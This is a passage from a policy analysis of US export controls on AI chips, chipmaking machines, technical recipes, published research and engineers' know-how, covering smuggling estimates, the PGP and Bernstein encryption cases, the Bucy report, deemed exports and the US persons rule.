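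In December 2024 BIS extended this to chipmaking machines. Modern machines contain chips, and almost every chip factory uses some American equipment, so the exporter of a foreign machine with even one chip in it must now assume that American law may apply, and find out whether it does before shipping. CSIS observes that this could in principle cover every chipmaking machine in the world, including those that Chinese companies build for Chinese customers. BIS does not expect those companies to obey, but the rule works on firms in allied countries because they have a lot to lose from American penalties.

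BIS also exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, from some of its rules on chipmaking machines. ASML's exports from the Netherlands therefore fall under Dutch law, provided the Dutch controls match the American ones. If ASML shipped the same machine from a country without matching controls, the American rules would apply. This gives toolmakers less reason to move production abroad, as several American firms had been doing. South Korea is not exempt, so its toolmakers face the American rules even when they ship from South Korea.

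Trade figures may explain why BIS wanted to extend its reach. Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025, while China's imports from all countries rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025. Some of the increase may be American machines shipped from factories in Singapore or Malaysia, but much of it went to foreign competitors. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, according to the House committee. Chinese factories were probably stocking up before the rules tightened. Except for EUV machines, the controls up to then had shifted China's purchases to other suppliers more than they had prevented them.

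### Taking a tool apart

A buyer who cannot get more of a tool may try to copy the one it has. An engineer can strip a finished chip layer by layer, photograph the circuits and work out much of the design, but will learn little about the manufacturing process and nothing about the attempts that failed.

Huawei had little need to copy Nvidia's designs. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the controls and supports them, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, which TSMC manufactured. By his account, Huawei then made no AI chips until 2024 because it had lost access to TSMC. Its designers still knew how to design advanced chips, but they had no factory that could make them.

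Copying a machine is even harder. Engineers who take apart a lithography machine can measure every part, but they still have to work out which measurements matter, how the supplier achieved them and how technicians adjusted the parts to work together. The control software usually comes only in compiled form, without the source code.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) make a broader version of this argument about weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. Scholars had often assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy the leader without repeating its mistakes. Gilli and Gilli think this was roughly true when technology was simpler. Before the First World War, Germany could imitate Britain's new battleships fairly quickly with its existing industry. China had much more trouble imitating American stealth fighters, despite cyber espionage and a far more open world economy.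 They attribute the difference to the complexity of modern weapons, which have so many interacting parts that a copier needs skills close to the original maker's before stolen plans or a captured example are much use.

Two cases a century apart cannot prove that complexity was the cause, since Germany in 1900 was also much closer to Britain in general industrial skill. A factory that has bought a machine also has an advantage over someone copying a fighter aircraft, because it can watch the machine work every day. But Chinese factories have run foreign machines for decades, and the House committee reports that Chinese toolmakers still lag behind foreign leaders in most of the categories needed for advanced chips. Gilli and Gilli's argument predicts this kind of delay but doesn't imply that it will be permanent.

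### Smuggling and unlicensed sales

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate's 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It then multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The results roughly agreed, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork. For the first, Epoch assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate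 fraud.

One of the largest suspected smuggling cases has become less certain. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, could not account for about 50,000 of them when Nvidia checked in 2025. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. These chips make up more than a third of the diverted computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. Epoch's model included the possibility that none of them had reached China, but its estimate still depends partly on this case.

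Customs records also suggest heavy smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Their firm sells data on the chip market, and most of the evidence for that total is private.

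Chinese companies also get chips by deceiving the manufacturer. TSMC made nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, for the Chinese design firm Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that by March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, which contain two of these dies each, and 600,000 of the single-die 910B. Those chips would have needed about 2.4 million dies. If both totals are right, TSMC could have supplied nearly all of the dies, even allowing for some losses in assembly. SMIC certainly made some, but Huawei's sales alone are poor evidence of how many SMIC can make.

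Unlicensed sales of machines are better documented. Between November 2020 and July 2022, Applied Materials, one of the largest American toolmakers, made or attempted 56 unlicensed shipments of ion implanters to SMIC. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The company sent American-made modules to its South Korean subsidiary, which shipped the equipment on to China. *Export Enforcement Update* (Dibble and McBride, 2026) explains that BIS rejected the argument that work done in South Korea had turned the machines into non-American products. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations.

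In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the shipments and the legal maximum. BIS (2026) called the penalty its second-highest ever. The agreement came more than three years after the last shipment, and SMIC had presumably been using the machines in the meantime.

### The computing gap

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of what China can build with its own chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. This is around 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's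 data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had about eight times Horinger's computing power.

Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, and at least two other Chinese data centres may be as large as Horinger, but the national figures are also far apart. According to Epoch AI's customs research, 72 per cent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

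Memory is a large part of Huawei's difficulty. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. By then the weakness of Huawei's individual chips should matter more, because the factories that make them cannot get EUV machines. If this is right, the memory ban will constrain Huawei for a few more years, and after that the controls will depend mostly on the machine ban.

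The controls explain only part of the gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might have bought far fewer chips even without the controls. But buyers in China have paid as much as twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled servers, which suggests that they wanted more servers than they could get legally.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares two American policies. Under the transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops smuggling and unapproved rental and cancels the H200 licences. The table gives the computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

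| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium thinks a mixed outcome between the two is more likely than either. Still, the estimates show how much the chip controls depend on the machine controls. Strict enforcement more than triples the American lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but raises it only from three times to five if production grows quickly.

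Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that strict controls would make Chinese production grow faster. If they are completely right, and strict enforcement leads to fast growth while the transactional policy leads to slow growth, Rhodium's figure for 2030 is five under either policy, and the only gain from strict enforcement is a wider lead in the years before. This is probably too pessimistic about the controls, because looser American rules would probably not slow China's push for self-sufficiency much. Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, now requires factories that expand to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, and has held back H200s that Washington was willing to sell.

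## Controls on blueprints, code and published research

A chipmaking machine stays controlled for as long as it is on the control list, but the owner of written instructions can usually end the controls on them by publishing them. For example, BIS can stop a company from sending a secret document to a factory in China, but the factory's engineers may freely read the same document if the company publishes it in a journal.

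### What counts as technology

*Technology Definitions*, a reference page from DTSA, the Pentagon office that reviews technology exports, defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item, or for tasks such as installing and repairing it. Development includes all work before serial production, such as design research, and production includes every stage of manufacture, from engineering to quality assurance.

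*Export Controlled Technology*, a guide from SLAC, a physics laboratory at Stanford, lists "information revealed through visual inspection" alongside documents and speech. A Chinese visitor who reads the settings off an etching machine's screen has therefore received technology, even if nobody meant to share it. Seeing only the outside of the machine would not normally count.

Under an older version of the rules, people could also release technology by applying abroad the "personal knowledge or technical experience" they had acquired in the United States, according to *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) from COGR, an association of research universities. This is about as close as export law has come to naming process knowledge. BIS dropped the wording when it rewrote the definition of a release in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration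 Regulations*.

A document can meet the definition without needing a licence. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the rule that the control list covers technology "required" for a listed item. BIS interprets "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance that put the item on the list. A recipe for an advanced chip may include a cleaning step that every factory uses, and that step alone would not need a licence.

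This test works only if someone can tell which details produce the performance. Intel's engineers often could not, as with the cooling hose. Most companies presumably avoid the problem by treating the whole recipe as controlled.

BIS distinguishes a drawing from the skill behind it. *Part 772*, the regulations' list of definitions, defines "build-to-print technology" as technology that is enough for an "inherently capable end user" to make a part from engineering drawings. It must not reveal design methods or detailed manufacturing know-how, and the user must not need the supplier's help, so the definition covers only recipients who already have the absorptive capacity to use the drawings.

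### One recipe, from draft to publication

The newest chips use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel that carries it. In September 2024 BIS added entry 3E905 to the control list for technology to develop or produce chips with these transistors, expressly including process recipes. The table traces one such recipe, which an engineer at an American chipmaker wrote and the company keeps secret.

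| What happens to the recipe | Does it need a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| The engineer writes it in Oregon | No |
| The engineer emails it to an American colleague in Texas | No |
| The engineer shows it to a foreign colleague in the same office | Possibly, under the deemed export rule |
| The company stores it on a server abroad | No, if the company encrypts it from end to end to BIS's standard and does not choose a server in China, Russia or another country under a US arms embargo |
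| The company emails it to its factory in an allied country | Yes, unless that country has matching controls and qualifies for an exception |
| That factory forwards it to a factory in China | Yes, because US law also covers re-exports |
| The engineer reads it over the telephone to a factory in China | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse |
| The company publishes it in a journal that anyone can buy | No |

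Encryption protects the company only while nobody abroad can read the file. BIS treats passwords and decryption keys as "access information", so giving either to someone in China can require the same permission as sending the unencrypted file.

A recipe for an older kind of transistor would fall outside entry 3E905, but a company might still need a licence to export it because of its destination. The 2022 controls on Chinese factories that make advanced chips cover documents as well as machines. Processors count as advanced if they are made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less, or if they use transistors that aren't flat.

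These rules are harder to enforce than the rules on machines. Emails do not go through customs, so officials usually have to learn about a transfer afterwards from a witness or an investigation. Companies also have their own reasons to protect valuable technical instructions, so the licence requirement matters most when a company wants to share them, for example because a Chinese partner has offered to pay.

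### Why publication ends the control

Two exclusions take most public science outside the regulations. The first covers published information, meaning unclassified technology or software available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. Authors can publish through a journal, an open conference, a library or a public website without BIS's permission, although company employees would normally need their employer's.

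An official example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) shows how fine the distinctions can be. A former doctoral student asks whether sending a thesis on controlled technology to a colleague overseas requires a licence. If the university library keeps the thesis on open shelves and lists it in the catalogue, the author can send it without a licence. If the only copy is less accessible, the author may need one, unless the thesis came from fundamental research.

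The second exclusion is for fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts the results before publication if the researchers intend to publish them, so they can discuss an unfinished project with foreign colleagues. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets, but giving the sponsor a right to block publication would usually end the exemption.

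The exemption applies even when the foreign partner is on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in guidance to exporters that an American professor can do fundamental research with a listed Chinese university, but the professor may need a licence to send the university a sample or an instrument. The exemption covers only what the research produces, so secret technology that a company lends to the project remains controlled.

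Both exclusions depend on what the owner does with the information, and hardly at all on how dangerous it is. If researchers decide to keep a result proprietary, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as subject to the regulations from then on. If two laboratories discovered the same way of etching a transistor, the one that planned to publish could send its method to Shanghai, while the other would need a licence until somebody published it.

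The policy came out of a Cold War argument. In 1976 a Pentagon panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, called for stricter control of technology transfers and played down the risk of reverse engineering. Phenomenal World's *Cold Controls* (2023), a review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of the subject, describes this as a new approach to regulating technology trade. Officials then also began to worry about universities and scientific meetings. In August 1982 the Defense Department's objections led authors to withdraw about a hundred papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego.

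A month later a National Academy of Sciences panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, known as the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and relying on America's ability to stay ahead.

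The panel allowed for a narrow grey area between open and classified work. Restrictions could make sense if a field was moving quickly from science to application, it had direct military uses or involved production techniques, the Soviet Union would soon gain a significant military benefit, and the Soviet Union could not easily get the information elsewhere. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a field with strong laboratories in many countries.

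In September 1985, President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-189, which set the general principle that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research, the government was to classify it. NSDD-189 also distinguished fundamental research from industrial development and production, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. The current export rules define fundamental research in almost the same way.

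The Corson panel's evidence is stronger for basic science than for chip production recipes, because the panel studied what the Soviet Union had gained from American universities, which did not run leading chip factories. But companies rarely publish those recipes, so the exclusion for published research probably weakens controls on chipmaking less than its wording might suggest.

### AI papers and open-source code

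AI researchers publish far more of their work than chip engineers do. Researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and laboratories everywhere could then use it. PyTorch, a widely used set of programs for building and training AI models, is free to download, so even a Chinese company on the Entity List can use it without a licence. Authors may also send an unpublished paper to foreign co-authors or reviewers if they intend to make it public.

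An AI laboratory's secret training code, by contrast, is software subject to the EAR, so the laboratory must check who will receive it and what they will do with it. But the control list covers little such code. In *AI Export Controls* (2025), a law review note, Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed only at niche models whose weights are private. One, from 2020, covered software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. Cremean argues that broader software controls would be ineffective, partly because so much of the underlying work is open source.

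AI laboratories therefore keep their methods from rivals mostly through their own secrecy. OpenAI's 2023 report on its GPT-4 model gave no details of the model's size, design or training data, citing competition and safety. No export rule required OpenAI to withhold these details, and if it had chosen to publish them, BIS could not have used the ordinary technology controls to stop it.

### The encryption cases

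The US government once tried to control the publication of computer code. During the Cold War it treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and Americans needed a State Department licence to export it. The rule also applied to code on public websites, because foreigners could download it.

In 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypts email. It soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. Officials required an export licence for such code on a disk but not for the same text in a printed book.

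PGP's supporters then used the difference to export a newer version. In 1997 they shipped it to Europe as a set of printed books with more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers scanned the pages, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program. The control created a great deal of proofreading but did not keep the code in the United States. Software's unusual completeness as a written instruction helped, because once the text was correct, people could run the program without the skill needed to write it.

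Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export it, which would include posting it online. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code was speech and that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get permission before they speak. The panel found that the encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. It limited its ruling to source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another.

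Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials would let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for most of the programs. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that code's ability to make a computer do something could affect how much the government may restrict it.

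Neither case ended with a final ruling on the licence rules. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its Bernstein decision so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, in January 2000, the government relaxed the rules to let people post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. A judge dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining restrictions against him.

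Junger's case settled that source code is protected speech, at least in the four states the Sixth Circuit covers. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may require a licence to publish it. The courts also haven't settled how much protection a compiled program gets, or whether any of this reasoning extends to model weights.

An engineer who emails a secret recipe to one factory has a much weaker free-speech claim than Bernstein. *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) concerned an American company that had sent missile technology to a French firm without a licence. The Ninth Circuit held that the government could control such transfers if the data related directly to a listed weapon and the exporter knew what it was for. BIS's licensing of private technology transfers is therefore fairly secure legally, but a rule against posting a method on a public website would invite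 another challenge like Bernstein's.

### Withholding a discovery

If the government cannot easily forbid publication, it can ask researchers to withhold work voluntarily. According to Phenomenal World, American officials experimented with voluntary controls on data soon after the Second World War. In 1981 a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and officials recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, before publication. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice.

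The same question arose again in late 2026, when AI models began finding weaknesses in encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the flaws to the government, restricted access to them, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attack by quantum computers.

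Several news outlets reported that the NSA had wanted a pause in this work, not only discretion. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, but could not establish whether all of them had agreed. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The joint statement did not mention a pause, and the NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

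Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering rules that might require researchers to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and might let the agency see important findings first. It was unclear whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

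Export law gives the government only part of what it seems to want. The companies' findings can count as controlled technology because the companies are keeping them secret, and sending them abroad may need a licence. But that control would lapse if the companies published them. The government's power to classify information generally covers only what it owns, pays for or otherwise controls, so it would struggle to classify a discovery that a company made with its own money.

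Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because their owners need time to repair them. But it argues that people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that adversaries can make the same discoveries even if American laboratories stop looking. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, made the second point more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

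The joint statement cites Goldwasser with approval even though the companies are withholding their methods. These positions are compatible because a laboratory can keep looking for flaws while delaying publication of those it finds. Anthropic already seems to treat findings differently depending on their likely effect. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and notes that the attack affected no systems in use.

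Withholding the written method probably hinders rivals more for a mathematical attack than for a chip recipe. A competent cryptographer with the full method could check and use it without visiting the people who found it, so keeping the document secret denies a rival most of what it would need. But a rival also doesn't need a special factory to rediscover the attack. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory with a similar model could too, especially now that it knows there are weaknesses to find.

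The benefit is therefore time, though perhaps not much. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will presumably take longer. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the lag is similar in cryptography, Chinese laboratories could find the same weaknesses before much of the internet has changed its encryption. They may take longer if the search needs a lot of computing power, which the chip controls have made harder for them to get.

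A pause in research would use up some of the same time. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to it, according to one of Reuters' sources, and American laboratories could have spent that time looking for other flaws that defenders need to know about. Limiting the work to people with American security clearances would also exclude many of the foreign experts these companies employ. The other source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

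## Controls on know-how held by people

A company can secure its written instructions, but an engineer who leaves still has the experience of using them. Governments cannot confiscate that experience, so they restrict whom skilled people may teach, help or work for.

### The Bucy report

Fred Bucy's Pentagon panel thought this kind of teaching and help deserved most of the government's attention. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, drew on four groups of specialists from industry and government, who studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, sat on the semiconductor group. All four groups concluded that the United States had to control design and manufacturing know-how above everything else. They defined know-how as "the detail of how to do things",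 which companies learn slowly and seldom give away by accident.

The panel ranked 17 ways of passing technology to another country from most to least effective. The higher a method ranked, the more active the seller's role in it.

| Rank | Ways of passing on technology, in order |
| --- | --- |
| 1–5 | Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in high-technology fields |
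| 6–9 | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how |
| 10–12 | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
| 13–17 | Licences without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

Engineering documents rank seventh, below training. A processing machine ranks sixth if the seller supplies know-how with it and eleventh if not. The Defense Science Board explains that in an active relationship the buyer asks a question, tries the answer, runs into something new and asks again, and that this usually continues for several years. The teaching achieves little unless the buyer also has a clear goal, competent people and good local suppliers.

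The ranking is expert opinion, and the panel called it "obviously arbitrary". Many of the specialists worked for companies that sold high-technology products, so they stood to gain if the government relaxed its controls on them. The Defense Department had an interest too. According to Phenomenal World, it had lost funding after the Vietnam War and had no real authority over trade in chips, and Bucy wanted to give it that authority. Still, the four groups ranked the channels in much the same way, even though they worked on very different industries. The studies of lasers, sapphire and Intel's factories also found that people learned most from continuing contact.

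The panel wanted to keep controls on some products and proposed judging each product by what it would let the buyer do. By that test, a powerful AI chip would probably still need a licence. The panel also wanted tight control of "keystone" equipment, meaning the one special machine that completes a production line. An EUV lithography machine is a modern example.

The panel also worried that Americans could work as key consultants to factories in Communist countries, and that citizens of those countries could train at American institutes and laboratories. It believed that export law already covered both activities if the technology was American, but that the people involved might not know this and the government might never find out.

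Three years later, the U.S. Congress adopted the panel's priorities almost word for word in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. It told the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies, with primary emphasis on "arrays of design and manufacturing know-how", keystone equipment, and goods that come with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how. As later amended, the Act also called for looser controls on a technology's products once the technology itself was adequately controlled.

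GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that the list rarely informed export controls, and GAO (2013) found that it was out of date and that the Defense Department had stopped updating it. One likely reason it was little used is that a licensing officer can compare a machine with a technical threshold, but can't learn from a list of important know-how who has it or whom they are teaching.

### Deemed exports

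Under the deemed export rule, showing a controlled recipe to a Chinese engineer in the United States may require the same permission as sending it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the rule to source code but not to compiled programs.

The engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country's rules apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a British citizen. The US government then treats any release to that person as an export to the United Kingdom. Similarly, a Chinese-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian.

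The rule exempts foreign-born people who are US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees, according to *Deemed Exports* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A Chinese engineer with a green card can therefore read a recipe that a colleague on a work visa may not see without a licence, even if the engineer plans to leave America and the colleague intends to stay. The engineer would still need a licence to pass on controlled American technology later in Shanghai, but BIS would be unlikely to notice if the engineer did so without one.

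BIS also excluded deemed exports from some of the licence requirements in its 2022 chip controls. American companies could therefore release the newly controlled technology for advanced computing and chipmaking to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence, although sending the same documents to China required one. Older national security controls could still apply to some of this technology. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General warned in October 2023, in *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports*, that the technology could end up with China's military. BIS told the auditors that it relied partly on the companies' internal safeguards.

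A year later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) concluded that BIS had still not minimised the risk. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, a trade law firm's summary, reports that the auditors checked 76 of the 17,801 licences approved for exports to China over five years and found none that broke the rules. This partly supports the auditors' criticism, because BIS seems to review applications competently but receives none for releases it has excluded from licensing.

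Companies have their own reason to guard their know-how, because a leak would also help their competitors. But the Bucy panel found that companies in most of the industries it studied were willing to sell know-how that others in the same industry considered secret, especially when they needed cash or wanted access to a closed market.

### Teaching and technical assistance

American law controls help with weapons more strictly than help with ordinary chips. The arms rules require approval for a "defense service". The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes this as assistance to foreigners, including training, at any stage from designing a weapon to repairing it. An American who trains a foreign air force to maintain a fighter jet needs approval for the training as well as for any spare parts supplied.

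Licence requirements for training are narrower for dual-use items. A lesson normally needs a licence only if it conveys controlled technology or supports a forbidden use, such as making missiles or chemical weapons. An instructor training staff at a Chinese chip factory would normally need a licence to explain the settings for a controlled production process, but not to teach general statistics.

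A seller that was allowed to export equipment may generally also supply the minimum technology the customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it, since the equipment would be of little use otherwise. But an engineer who spends weeks at a customer's factory will probably answer questions that go beyond the manual, and it isn't always clear which answers are part of that minimum.

### The US persons rule

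The chip controls that BIS announced on 7 October 2022 also applied to what Americans do abroad. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a summary for its researchers, lists restrictions on US persons alongside those on chips and machines. The restrictions on US persons took effect on 12 October.

A US person now needs a licence to deliver or service items, including technology, if they know the items will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, even if the items are not American. The rule covers factories that make advanced processors, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or the more advanced kinds of DRAM, the working memory in computers. An American engineer who repairs a Japanese machine at such a factory may therefore break American law, even though the machine needs no American licence.

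Chinese chip companies employed many Americans, often people born in China or Taiwan who had become US citizens while working in Silicon Valley. In October 2022, the Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, including Gerald Yin, founder of the toolmaker AMEC. Naura, another Chinese toolmaker, reportedly told its American engineers to stop development work immediately.

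The count covers only senior executives at listed companies, so it leaves out ordinary engineers and private firms. It also does not show how many people left. Some could move to work the rule did not cover, and others could give up their American citizenship. AMEC's 2024 annual report listed Yin as a Chinese national.

The rule affected equipment servicing immediately. ASML told its American staff to stop supporting customers in China while it studied the rule. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew engineers from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and stopped installing new machines there. Lam expected the October controls as a whole to reduce its 2023 sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Most of that reduction was presumably due to the restrictions on machines and parts, so the figure is a poor measure of the value of the engineers' help.

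Later in October 2022, BIS clarified that the rule did not apply to clerical and administrative work. In October 2023, it exempted most Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in a group of allied countries. An American at ASML could then follow Dutch export law like everyone else at the company, but an American employed by a Chinese chipmaker still needed a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* describes other problems companies had complying with the chip rules and the steps BIS took to address them.

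YMTC survived the withdrawal, and its parent company reportedly applied in August 2026 for a $4.9 billion stock market listing, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is unclear how much the withdrawal slowed YMTC, because no one knows how the company would have done with American help. The rule was probably most effective at first, because it removed experienced people before anyone had trained replacements. A continuing ban on Americans has much less effect once Chinese or other foreign engineers have learned the same work.

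### Staff who already know the technology

When BIS began controlling technology for gate-all-around transistors on 6 September 2024, Chinese and other foreign engineers were already working on these transistors at American companies. BIS had to decide whether to apply the deemed export rule to them. It issued a general licence, which requires no application, to cover foreign employees and contractors who already had their jobs on that date.

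The control started with new recruits and covers more of the workforce as earlier hires leave. For example, a Chinese engineer on a work visa who joined a chipmaker in August 2024 could continue to read the company's gate-all-around recipes, but one who joined that October needed an individual licence to do so, even if both worked on the same problem.

Having to apply for a licence can make it harder to hire someone. The *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives an average processing time of 62 days in 2025, across about 30,500 applications of all kinds. A two-month delay will probably matter to a graduate with another job offer, though it may hardly matter to a customer buying a machine that takes months to build. The employer also can't be sure that BIS will approve the application.

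Applying the control to everyone at once would have been far more disruptive. Companies would have had to move engineers off their own projects, and their teams would have lost any knowledge those engineers had not yet passed on. Refusing a licence also would not have erased what the engineers knew. The Bucy panel made the same point when it called the release of know-how "irreversible". An engineer who loses access to years of work also has a good reason to look for another job, perhaps in China.

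The price of avoiding this is that the general licence exempts the people who know most about the technology. It was probably still the right choice, since the people it covers are also the ones whose departure would do the most harm. (When the government told Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two AI models from all foreign nationals, including its own employees, the company switched them off for everyone.)

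### What the American rules miss

The biggest gap in these controls is general skill. A chip engineer who has spent ten years investigating defects has learned which measurements to distrust and which explanations to try first. American trade-secret law lets employees take this experience to a new job, but not the employer's secrets. California, home to many chip companies and AI laboratories, also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. Export law covers such experience mainly when it includes controlled technology or when the US persons rule applies.

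That rule doesn't cover a Taiwanese engineer who has always worked in Taiwan. BIS can still forbid the engineer to pass on controlled American technology, but not to take a job at SMIC and use skills learned at TSMC. A Chinese citizen who trained at an American company can also go home and use general skills there. This weakens the controls most in chipmaking, because many of the world's experienced production engineers are Taiwanese, South Korean or Japanese.

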